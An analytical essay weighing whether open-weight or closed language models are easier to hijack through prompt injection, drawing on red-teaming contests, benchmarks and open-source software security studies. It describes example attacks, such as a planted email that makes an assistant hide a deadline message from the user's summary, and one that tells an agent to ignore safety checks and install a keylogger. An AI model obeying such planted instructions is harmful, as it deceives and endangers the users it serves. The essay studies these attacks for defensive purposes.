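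Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, built on Swire's work and warned AI researchers against borrowing their conclusions from software. Publishing a software flaw often helps defence because a patch is usually quick to make, removes the flaw completely and spreads easily. They were writing about misuse of AI, where the "flaw" may be something like people's habit of trusting a familiar voice on the phone. A hijacked email assistant is a different problem, but the same test applies to it, namely whether the weakness is "baked into the fundamentals of the system" or a fairly superficial change would remove it.

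### Higher exposure now, lower exposure later

Hoepman and Jacobs (2008), in *Increased security through open source*, reject the idea that openness makes no difference. They distinguish a system's security, which they define by the number and severity of its flaws, from its exposure, the likelihood of a successful attack. Publishing the source doesn't change the flaws, so security stays the same at first, but exposure rises because attackers can see more. Over time, they argue, both measures improve because users find and fix flaws and developers take more care when people are watching.

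They also think closed systems look safer than they are. Source code leaks, as parts of Windows NT's did, and attackers can find flaws without it. A closed system's true exposure therefore rises towards what it would have been if the system had been open from the start. Meanwhile, only the vendor can issue patches, so nobody can if the vendor goes out of business or drops the product.

Their disagreement with Anderson is mostly about f. They assume that open systems get fixed faster and cite evidence that open-source patches took about half as long, although Guido Schryen later found that patching depended more on the vendor than on openness. They also limit the claim to general-purpose software. Where people can't easily patch a system, such as the software inside a device, they say different considerations may apply. An open-weight model falls between these two cases, because the operator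 can easily replace the file but needs a better one to replace it with.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* offers a partial test of the claim that exposure rises early and falls later. It compares software flaws announced publicly at once with flaws first reported privately. According to the researchers' summary for LSE, which draws on 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 firms, attacks on the immediately announced flaws started and ended sooner, but the total was about the same. The timing is what Hoepman and Jacobs would expect, but the similar totals look more like Anderson's result. The test is only partial because the study compared ways of disclosing flaws and included no system that went from closed to open.

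### Do models have separate flaws that someone can remove?

This argument depends on defenders removing the flaws they find. If they remove none, their discoveries have no effect, d drops out, and the open-to-closed ratio is a. Openness could then only help attackers or, at best, make no difference. It therefore matters a great deal whether a language model has flaws in Anderson's sense.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, give conditions under which repeated testing and repair would eventually protect an AI system against every attack on a finite list. Testers must have some minimum chance of finding each remaining attack in every round, each discovery must lead to a repair that works, and later updates must not undo earlier repairs. With a million possible attacks and a 1% chance of finding each remaining one per round, their formula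 gives a 99% chance of covering them all within about 1,850 rounds.

That encouraging result assumes testers have a 1% chance of finding a given flaw in each round, which is high. If they instead try one email per round, drawn at random from a million wordings, the chance of finding any particular one is one in a million, and the same guarantee takes about 18 million rounds. There are also far more than a million possible emails, since Nate could have offered sushi instead of pizza, or written in Portuguese. Whether his note counts as one flaw or a million depends on how far the repair generalises. Blocking only the reported wording removes almost none of the possible attacks, but a repair that stops every friendly note asking for an urgent confirmation removes a whole family of them.

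Longer contexts and new tools also keep adding possible attacks. Majumdar and Chavan show that a defender could then eventually stop each attack but still always have at least one left to stop, and an outsider needs only one that currently works.

Even in ordinary code, a fix may not remove much. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents attacked and repaired software in turn, and the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one of those rounds, the patch stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the patch and found another way in. The rounds came from continuing sessions, so they aren't independent trials, and 115 out of 117 isn't a general failure rate for patches. Still, the results are a reason to set f well below the share of flaws that receive a patch.

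Flaws in models seem harder to fix than flaws in code. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) points out that small code changes often fix software flaws, while many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. Researchers have worked for more than a decade on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an image classifier, with little progress. If David C is right that prompt injection follows from a model's failure to separate instructions from data, the million wordings of an attack all exploit one flaw that nobody knows how to remove.

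Training can still make a hostile email less likely to work, as ASIDE did, even if it can't remove the weakness. In Anderson's terms, this is closer to starting again with a lower K than to removing flaws one at a time. Public research on an open-weight model could still improve security in this way, by leading to a better successor.

The second assumption, that removing one flaw leaves the others unchanged, also doesn't hold for models. A patch to one function in a program usually leaves most of the code unchanged, but retraining a model can change its response to any email, including those the retraining wasn't meant to address. Resistance to one trick may extend to similar ones, or the model may become easier to fool in some other way. Majumdar and Chavan cite work showing that further fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, so a defender can't assume that earlier protections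 still work after an update.

Never changing the model has one advantage here. An operator's own copy of an open-weight model can't lose the resistance to attack it already has, though it also won't become more resistant as attackers keep learning.

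## How open and closed backends compare in attack tests

The best closed models resisted attacks better than the best open-weight ones in most tests from 2025 and 2026. But some closed models did worse than open ones, and the two kinds often ran with different filters and settings. So the results don't show that publishing a model's weights makes an agent easier to hijack.

### Tests with human attackers

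Bazinska and colleagues collected the attacks for their b3 benchmark through an online game in which 947 players tried to make ten simulated agents do things such as leak data or misuse a tool. The game randomly gave each player one of seven backends, six of which were closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The players came up with 194,331 different attacks, and 10,935 of them worked. The researchers replayed the successful attacks on all seven models and kept the best 210, spread evenly over the ten agents.

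They then tested 34 models. Each agent came in three versions: one with minimal security instructions, one with stronger instructions, and one in which the backend also had to act as a judge looking for attacks. With 21 attacks per agent and five repetitions, each model went through 3,150 trials. The benchmark scores each response from 0 to 1 by how close it came to the attacker's goal. A model's vulnerability score is the average of these scores, not the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

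Closed models took the top places, led by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 0.34, which was better than OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering) turned off. Bazinska and colleagues concluded that open models "are not lagging too far behind".

They also point out that the comparison favours closed models, because these usually came with their providers' filters while the open models ran without any. The design may also favour open models in one respect, because the players wrote their attacks mostly against closed models and nobody tailored one to Kimi K2 Thinking. The benchmark also includes attacks that a user types in directly, which matter less for an email assistant whose attackers are outsiders.

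The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week public contest, is closer to the email assistant's situation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The organisers asked providers to switch off their filters, so the contest compared the models themselves.

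In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and its reply to the user gave no hint of it. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email tells the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

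Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% against the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking. They had the most success against a closed model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Attackers broke Gemini and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.1 at least once in every scenario those models faced, but broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

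The other two open models were Qwen3 VL from Alibaba and SecAlign 70B, which Meta had trained specifically to resist injection. As a group, the four open models resisted attacks less well than the Claude and GPT models. But when the organisers replayed a sample of successful attacks on every model, 51% worked on Amazon's closed Nova 1 Premier, almost as many as the 53% that worked on Qwen3 VL.

Gemini's 8.5% rate includes tasks in which the agent looks at screenshots and clicks, where attackers succeeded 16.2% of the time. Kimi K2 Thinking's rate excludes those tasks because the model can't read images. Without them, Gemini would still have come last, but by a much smaller margin.

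For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Attackers succeeded once per 200 attempts against Opus 4.5, once per 21 against Kimi K2 Thinking and once per 12 against Gemini. Successes had not become rarer even after 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, as they would have if attackers had been using up a small stock of weaknesses. This is what one would expect from Anderson's exception for systems with a vast number of rare flaws.

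However, the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a slightly reworded attack counted as a new success. One template, which told the model it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The steady rate could therefore come from many separate weaknesses or from a few that attackers can exploit by repeatedly rewording their attacks, but in both cases an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds.

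The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages. Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas an outsider emailing a company would have to guess. Each attack also ran only once, and some failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model. Anthropic, whose models ranked best, proposed the contest and commented on its design. But the contest hid the models' names, so attackers couldn't easily have favoured Claude.

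### Public attacks and tailored attacks

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much a result can depend on the choice of attacks. CAISI gave each model a simulated workspace with emails, a calendar and documents, and hid hostile instructions in them. It first used 31 publicly available attacks. For each combination of model, attacker's goal and hiding place, CAISI chose the attack that did best in a trial run, then tested it on new scenarios. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

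GLM-5.2 looked impossible to hijack when CAISI tested it with public attacks. CAISI then used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than the other open models, but fewer than the closed American models.

The tailored test covered only one attack goal and one hiding place, with five runs. CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open models. The closed models also had their providers' safeguards active, while CAISI ran the open models on its own servers without any. It's unclear how much these safeguards helped, since some target dangerous requests from users and may not detect a hostile email.

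GLM-5.2's result still looks better than what CAISI found for DeepSeek's open-weight models in September 2025. Those models were more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American ones. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attackers could more easily trick them into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details. But the two evaluations covered different models, so they don't measure a trend. The 2026 assessment also can't separate the effect of openness from differences between Chinese and American developers, because all the open models were Chinese and all the closed ones American.

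Other work confirms that fixed attacks make models look safer than they are. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), a standard attack from an existing test kit broke 2 of 80 scenarios, while an automated attacker that adjusted its attempts to the target's responses broke 6 of 80 with only 25 queries to the target. The paper also reports that models resisted attacks less well as the attacking model became stronger. If an operator keeps one backend for years, its first test result will therefore increasingly overstate its security as attackers get better models.

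Attacks written for one model also tend to fail on another. In the LLMail-Inject contest, some teams sent an identical email to two models behind the same defence. *CounterSteer* (2026) calculates that an email that had worked on one model worked on the other in 44 of 307 cases (14.3%). A benchmark like b3, whose attacks come mostly from tests on closed models, may therefore underestimate how easily someone could hijack an open model.

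Results for the newest models are harder to find. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, but the joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) measured how well the model could attack other systems, not how well it resisted hijacking.

### Models that are too weak to hijack

A model can also resist an attack because it isn't capable enough to carry out the attacker's instructions. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both attack resistance and capability. They simulated more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, and built an automated attacker that could plant text in emails, tool descriptions and add-on skills. The attacker had up to ten tries to refine each attack against an agent running GPT-5.1. The researchers then replayed the successful attacks on other agents and also tested those agents on ordinary tasks without attacks.

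The table shows results for attacks by outsiders. The harness is the software that surrounds the model and runs the agent loop. OpenClaw is one that people can run on their own machines.

| Harness | Backend | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 80.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B (open) | 28.5% | 36.2% |
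| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 86.3% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open) | 41.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 80.8% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 87.0% |

With OpenAI's harness, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B looks safer than the two closed models. But it completed only about a third of its ordinary tasks and none in the travel category, so some attacks probably failed because the model couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions.

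In telecoms, attackers succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B 53.1% of the time, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.4. GPT-OSS-120B completed fewer of its ordinary tasks in office workflows than in telecoms (56.8% compared with 65%), yet attackers succeeded against it only 7.2% of the time in office workflows, so weakness at ordinary tasks doesn't fully explain how often attacks succeed.

The three OpenClaw results are a fairer comparison because the backends were about equally good at their ordinary work. Attacks succeeded most often against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at more than twice the rate for GPT-5.5. But DeepSeek's rate was only six percentage points higher than GPT-5.2's, while the two closed models were 18 points apart. The automated attacker had practised on an OpenAI model, so attacks tailored to DeepSeek might have widened its gap with both.

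The harness also affected the results. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.7% to 35.6% when it ran in OpenClaw instead of OpenAI's software. That drop is larger than the difference between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro within OpenClaw. Claude and Gemini each ran only in their own developer's harness, so the last two rows are weak evidence about the models alone.

In another comparison using OpenClaw, attacks succeeded less often against the open models. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 37% against GPT-5.2, 35% against Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick and 31% against the open-weight DeepSeek-R1. After the researchers added defences, such as extra checks before the agent could run a command, the rates fell to 28%, 22% and 19%.

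This is fairly weak evidence for open models. The tests used a fixed set of attacks, and the paper's example is a crude instruction to ignore earlier safety checks and install a keylogger. Without the added defences, the margins of error for GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick overlap, so only DeepSeek-R1's advantage is clear. The paper doesn't report how well each backend did its ordinary work, so DeepSeek-R1 may have resisted some attacks only because it was less capable. The abstract calls the same percentages "injection mitigation success", which would reverse the ranking, but the results section consistently treats them as rates of successful attacks.

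### What could explain the gap

Provider filters explain at most part of the closed models' lead. They may have helped in b3 and in CAISI's tests, but the arena's organisers had them switched off, and the Claude and GPT models still did better there than the open ones.

Reasoning seems to make models harder to attack. In b3 it did so for most models, though two of the smallest became easier to attack. The arena's organisers replayed the same successful attacks on Kimi K2 with reasoning on and off, and 30% worked with it on, against 35% with it off. During the contest, Claude Opus 4.5 beat Kimi K2 by a factor of nearly ten, even though only Kimi had reasoning on. Kimi's win over GPT-5.1 in b3 is less impressive because only Kimi had reasoning on there too.

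Age probably accounts for part of the gap. Open models trail closed ones by several months in general ability, and newer versions of a model often resist attacks better. When the arena's organisers replayed their collection of attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found attack success rates of 26.3% for GPT-5 and 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4. However, the rate for the small GPT-5-Nano was only 8.4%, so neither age nor ability reliably predicts how well a model resists attacks.

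In CAISI's assessment, for example, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in general ability. But the closed models in the security tests were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 or later. A comparison with GPT-5.2 would have shown whether GLM-5.2 was less secure than closed models of similar ability or only less secure than the latest ones.

The developer's effort looks like the most important factor. In the arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same on graduate-level science questions, yet attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Across all 13 models, more capable ones were only slightly harder to attack, and the relationship could easily have arisen by chance. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training matter more than its ability. All three Claude models did well, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Nova 1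 Premier did badly, although all five are closed.

Some developers also have better training data. The arena's organisers gave the participating labs all the attacks on their own models and on the open-weight ones, while the public got only 95 attacks, all on Qwen. The participating labs included Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta, but not Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot, which made three of the four open models. The participants' advantage in the next round comes from taking part rather than from keeping their weights secret.

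A developer can also invest in this kind of testing and release open weights. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists three rounds of attack tests that Gray Swan, the security company behind the arena, ran before Reflection released Beam's weights. One round used Shade, an automated attacker that Anthropic has also used to evaluate Claude. Reflection's headline safety figure, that Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, measures how Beam handles misuse by users, not how well it resists hostile emails.

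Openness may still indirectly affect how much effort developers put into security. A company that sells access to a closed agent loses business if the agent becomes known for leaking customers' email, while a company that gives its weights away may earn nothing from the operators who suffer attacks. That could make closed developers spend more on security, but none of these tests measured this effect.

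### A test that would isolate openness

Apart from random variation, a model responds to an email the same way whether or not its weights are public. Publishing the weights does change what attackers can learn, who supplies the filters and how updates reach the agent. To measure the effect of openness, a tester should therefore compare open and closed deployments of the same weights, with the same harness, reasoning setting and tasks.

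Suppose a developer has finished a model but not yet released it. A tester randomly splits skilled attackers into two groups and gives them equal time and computing power. One group can use only the interface, and the other also gets the weights. Both groups attack the model with and without the developer's filter. The table shows invented results, as successful attacks per 1,000 attempts.

| | With the developer's filter | Without a filter |
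| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers have only the interface | 30 | 50 |
| Attackers also have the weights | 60 | 100 |

With the same filter on both models, the rates are 30 for the closed model and 60 for the open one, so publishing the weights has doubled the risk. That factor of two is a rough estimate of *a* in the extension of Anderson's formula, the amount by which openness speeds up attackers. If the two rows had been identical, publishing the weights would have given attackers no advantage. Without a filter, the open model's rate is 100, more than three times that of the closed product, but part of that difference comes from the missing filter, which an operator could replace.

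The existing tests are far from filling in this table. In b3, the arena and DTap, the attackers treated every model as a black box, even those they could have downloaded. The tests therefore didn't measure the main disadvantage that openness could bring, and may make open models look more secure than they are.

CAISI could have filled in part of the top row by running the same tailored search on its own bare copy of GLM-5.2 and on Z.ai's hosted version, since Z.ai both publishes the weights and sells access to the model. It tested only its own copy and warned that results might differ on a hosted service, especially for security. Because the weights were already public, comparing the two would have shown only the effect of Z.ai's filters and settings, not the effect of keeping the weights secret.

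Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before publishing the weights, which created a chance to test whether keeping weights secret makes a model harder to attack. A tester could have had one group attack the model during those days and a second, equally skilled group attack it afterwards using the weights. The second group would have had to work without knowing what the first had learned, because otherwise the test could not have separated the effect of having the weights from the effect of practice.

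A single test of this kind would still cover only the period around release. To compare open and closed backends over years, the tester would have to repeat it every few months with new attackers, and update each copy only when deployed agents would get the update.

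## Whether public scrutiny has made open-source software safer

Eric Raymond, an advocate of open-source software, wrote in the 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that if enough people read and test a program, someone will soon notice almost any problem and someone will see how to fix it. The open letter of July 2026 applies the same reasoning to open-weight models.

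Researchers have been checking software records for more than twenty years to see whether public scrutiny makes open-source software safer. They have found that some open-source programs become safer with age, but slowly, and that serious flaws often survive for years in code that anyone could read. They haven't found that open programs are clearly safer than closed ones.

### Published flaws in 17 programs

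*Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) compared eight open-source programs with nine closed ones that did similar jobs. Schryen took the flaws from a US government database and counted only those published between each version's release and January 2009. The table shows the average number of days between published flaws, so a higher number means that flaws were published less often.

| Type of program | Closed | Open source |
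| --- | --- | --- |
| Web browser | Internet Explorer 7: 13 | Firefox 2: 5 |
| Email | Outlook Express 6: 121 | Thunderbird 1: 14 |
| Web server | Microsoft IIS 5: 41 | Apache 2: 41 |
| Office software | Microsoft Office 2003: 19 | OpenOffice 2: 63 |
| Operating system | Windows 2000: 9; Windows XP: 9; Mac OS X: 5 | Red Hat Linux 4: 5; Debian Linux 3.1: 6 |
| Database | Oracle 10g: 30; DB2 v8: 136 | MySQL 5: 46; PostgreSQL 8: 59 |

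Firefox looks much worse than Internet Explorer, OpenOffice looks much better than Microsoft Office, and the two web servers are tied. Schryen concluded that something other than openness probably determines how often people publish flaws. He also warned against using these rates to rank the programs.

The number of published flaws in a program depends both on how many mistakes its code contains and on how much people look for them. Thunderbird had 110 published flaws in about four years, and Outlook Express had 23 in about seven. Thunderbird may have had more mistakes, but researchers may also have found its code easier to search, or Microsoft may have fixed some flaws in Outlook Express without announcing them. A program's size and number of users also affect the count, and Schryen didn't have reliable figures for either.

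He also compared how serious the flaws were, using a standard scale from 0 to 10. The typical score was 5.7 for the open-source programs and 6.8 for the closed ones. Highly severe flaws made up about 30% of flaws in a typical open-source program and 46% in a typical closed one. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second was close (p = 0.06). With only 17 programs, the test could easily miss a real difference, so open-source flaws may have been somewhat less severe on average.

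In 12 of the 17 programs, people kept publishing new flaws at a roughly steady rate. This is some evidence against Raymond's claim, because new flaws should have become rarer if scrutiny were depleting them.

### Do the flaws run out?

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, had asked this question in 2004 and reached an unwelcome answer for people who hunt for flaws. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. If she publishes it with a fix, attackers learn about it too, and they break into machines whose owners haven't installed the fix. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If she keeps quiet, there is some probability p that an attacker will find the flaw later. That attacker's secret attacks then cost C_priv, and when the flaw eventually becomes public, the cost C_pub follows anyway. Publishing reduces the expected damage only if

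p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret attacks do a tenth as much damage as public ones, finding and disclosing a flaw reduces the expected damage only if p, the chance that someone else would find it later, is more than 1/1.1, or about 91%. Rescorla thought p was usually far lower. If a program has so many flaws that finding some doesn't noticeably reduce the number left, two people will rarely find the same one.

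He looked for signs that the supply of undiscovered flaws was shrinking in two closed operating systems, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and two open-source ones, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None showed a statistically significant fall in the rate at which people found flaws. The estimated decline was steeper for the two open-source systems, but they had only 39 and 51 flaws, so that could easily have been due to chance.

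Rescorla then pooled 1,391 flaws from many programs in a way that deliberately favoured finding a decline. Even so, his fitted curve implies that it would take about 2.8 years for people to find half of the flaws. (His text gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another.)

Rescorla's argument has an exception. If a developer can fix a flaw without revealing it, the harm from publishing disappears, and finding flaws may be worthwhile after all. Rescorla thought this was generally impossible for open-source software, where anyone can read the fix, but might be possible for closed software. It is easier still for a closed model that runs on its developer's own servers, because attackers never receive a copy of the new version to compare with the old one.

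Rescorla also assumed that people find flaws in random order. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, disputed this using records from OpenBSD, an open-source operating system. According to Schryen, different people's discoveries of flaws in OpenBSD were correlated, which makes publishing flaws look more worthwhile. The correlation seems plausible, since researchers read the same papers, use similar tools and tend to search the same parts of a program.

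The best evidence that flaws do run out also comes from OpenBSD. Ozment and Schechter chose it for *Milk or Wine* because its developers were known for putting security first, so if scrutiny didn't work there, it probably didn't work anywhere. They checked old versions of the code to find when each flaw first appeared, rather than relying on estimates in a database. They called a flaw foundational if it was already present in version 2.3, released in May 1998.

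Over the next seven and a half years, people reported 140 flaws in OpenBSD, 87 of them foundational. They reported about 58 of the foundational flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant fall. But progress was slow, and finding half of the foundational flaws took at least 2.6 years. That figure is a minimum because some were probably still undiscovered when the study ended.

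Ozment and Schechter tried seven mathematical models of the falling rate, and only one fitted acceptably. It has the same form as Anderson's K/t, with t measured from some time before the study began. According to this model, people were finding a foundational flaw about every 20 days at the start of the study and every 42 days at the end. Anderson's formula would give the same decline if the code had already had the equivalent of almost seven years of testing before 1998. The rate would then take about 14 more years to halve again at the same level of effort.

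However, nobody recorded how much effort people put into searching, so reports could also have fallen because researchers lost interest. This explanation is plausible because Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people contributing security fixes to Mozilla's software and to Apache Tomcat, which runs web applications, rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. That could mean that more flaws bring in more fixers, or that more people produce more fixes.

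In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They concluded that both had become more secure, but that today's developers don't necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. Developers can therefore keep fixing a program's old flaws while adding new ones.

### The quiet period after a release

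*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) examined 700 releases of 38 popular programs. In 62% of the releases, the first exploitable flaw took longer to find after release than the second took to find after the first. If flaws turned up at a constant rate, this would happen only about half the time. The finding is the opposite of what would happen if scrutiny removed the easiest flaws first, since people would then find flaws fastest just after release.

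They called this quiet period a honeymoon and suggested that it ends as attackers become familiar with the program. In 77% of cases, the first flaw also affected an earlier version, so people had already had at least one release in which to find it.

Openness made little difference. The first flaw was typically reported 115 days after release for open-source software and 98 days for closed software, although attackers could read the open code from the first day. After the first discovery, the search for more flaws also sped up less in open-source programs than in closed ones. This is some evidence that publishing code does not give attackers an immediate advantage. But the study counted only publicly reported flaws, so it would have missed any that attackers found and kept secret.

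If attacks on language models follow the same pattern, an operator who keeps one backend for years gets only one honeymoon, whether the model is open or closed, while regular updates might provide several. But updates may not help much if attackers can reuse what they know against new models, and one template in the prompt injection arena worked on nine models.

### Four years in public view

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of how long flaws last. It covers 5,914 flaws in 11 open-source projects, including Linux, Firefox and Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser. The researchers used each project's public history of changes to estimate when each flaw was introduced. For the 1,171 flaws whose origins were known, the estimates were close on average but unreliable for individual flaws.

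The average flaw had been in the code for about four years before someone fixed it. Project averages ranged from about two years in Chromium to almost nine in Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. The average was seven years in OpenSSL, which encrypts traffic for many websites. These were all well-known projects, and their code was public throughout.

The ages of the flaws closely followed an exponential curve. Taken literally, this means that a flaw's chance of being fixed doesn't depend on how long it has already survived. With an average lifetime of 1,501 days, the chance is about 22% in any given year, whether the flaw is one year old or eight. A flaw that has survived for years in public code is therefore no closer to being found. (The study could include only flaws that someone eventually fixed, so the true picture may be worse.)

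The fixed flaws were also getting older, by about 43 days per year on average. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought the more likely explanation was that programmers were adding flaws at least as fast as they were fixing them. They thought it unlikely that programmers were now adding so few flaws that mostly old ones were left to find, because the shape of the curve should then have changed, and it didn't. However, vulnerable code was younger than the rest of the code, and in Chromium this difference was growing, which they took as a possible sign of maturity.

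They also looked at fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers are good at finding mistakes in how a program uses memory, but introducing them didn't significantly shorten how long those mistakes lasted. Outsiders can't repeat this study on a closed program because its history of changes is private, whereas the public history of open-source software at least lets them measure how well scrutiny is working.

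### More people writing code

Raymond's "eyeballs" can belong to people who read code or to people who change it, and those who change it also create flaws. Meneely and Williams (2009) studied the core of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 to see whether having many contributors made it safer or meant "too many cooks in the kitchen". According to Millar's (2022) summary in *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software*, files changed by nine or more developers were sixteen times as likely to have a known flaw as files changed by fewer.

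That doesn't prove that the extra developers caused the flaws. Large, complicated files need more changes and probably also attract more people looking for flaws. *Linus's Law*, by Favato, Ishitani and colleagues, supports the opposite view, with "More Eyes Fewer Flaws" in its subtitle. But its first study covered only seven Java projects, and ordinary bugs aren't the same as security flaws. At most, Meneely and Williams's result is a reason not to assume that code with many contributors also has many reviewers.

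The warning applies less to open-weight models, because a single developer usually trains the model. The nearest equivalent is a chain of modified copies, in which one person fine-tunes a model and another fine-tunes the result.

### Heartbleed

Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, is the best-known case of a serious mistake in public code that few people were reading. To test a connection, one computer could send another a short message, state its length, and ask for it back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive the byte along with whatever came next in the server's memory. That could include passwords or the secret keys that protected the site.

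A volunteer wrote the faulty code, and one of OpenSSL's few main developers reviewed it and missed the mistake. OpenSSL released the code in March 2012 and didn't fix it until April 2014, leaving hundreds of thousands of websites vulnerable. Anyone could have read the faulty lines, but Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, later said of the major open-source flaws of 2014 that "the eyeballs weren't really looking". The project had only one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

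Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, then found Heartbleed independently within a short time of each other. Mehta was reviewing OpenSSL's source code. The Codenomicon engineers were improving a tool that tests programs from the outside, which doesn't require reading the code. The near-simultaneous discovery illustrates the correlation that Ozment described, and it suggests that an attacker could soon have found the flaw too.

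Heartbleed was in OpenSSL's code for two years, less than a third as long as the average OpenSSL flaw. It was unusual because of the damage it could do.

The publicity brought money and people to OpenSSL. By the end of 2016, developers were making three times as many changes a month, had simplified the code considerably and had found and fixed 91 more flaws. The published flaws made OpenSSL appear to be getting worse during the years when it improved most.

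The case therefore supports both sides. Public code didn't attract enough reviewers until after a disaster, but once companies were willing to pay for the work, outsiders could do it without the original developers' permission. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, relay a concern that this problem is built into open source, because those who benefit from a project often have little reason to contribute to it. Operators of a free open-weight model are in the same position, since each would like someone else to pay for testing it.

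### The xz backdoor

Unlike Heartbleed, the backdoor in xz Utils was deliberate. Xz Utils is a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include, and in 2024 it depended mainly on one tired volunteer. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years contributing useful changes, while other accounts complained that the project was moving too slowly. The volunteer eventually let Jia Tan publish new versions.

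In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have let the holder of a secret key run commands remotely through SSH, the usual way to log in to a server. The harmful code was inside files that looked like compressed test data, which people can't usefully read. The instructions that unpacked it were in the release package that Linux distributors downloaded, but not in the public source repository, where a reviewer would normally look.

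Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the open-source database PostgreSQL, discovered the xz backdoor about five weeks later. He was measuring the database's performance, not reviewing xz, when he noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz, compared the package with the public code and published his findings on 29 March. The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

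It's hard to call this a success for public review, since the discovery depended on one curious engineer noticing a half-second delay caused by the backdoor. But openness helped once he became suspicious. He could examine the source code, find the cause and give others enough evidence to check it within hours. If the same delay had come from a closed program, he could have reported it to the supplier or examined the compiled code, which would have been harder. And if one of the supplier's employees had planted the backdoor, the report might have gone to that employee.

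### AI reviewers in 2026

Until recently, thorough scrutiny was scarce because skilled people had to do most of it. AI has greatly reduced the human effort required. In March 2026, Mozilla and Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security flaws in Firefox in two weeks. In April, Mozilla said that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had identified.

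By comparison, people published 167 flaws in Firefox 2 during its first 27 months. The two counts may define flaws differently, but the new count is very large for a single release. Firefox had been open source for more than twenty years, with professional security staff, fuzzers and cash rewards for outsiders who reported flaws, yet a better reviewer still found hundreds more.

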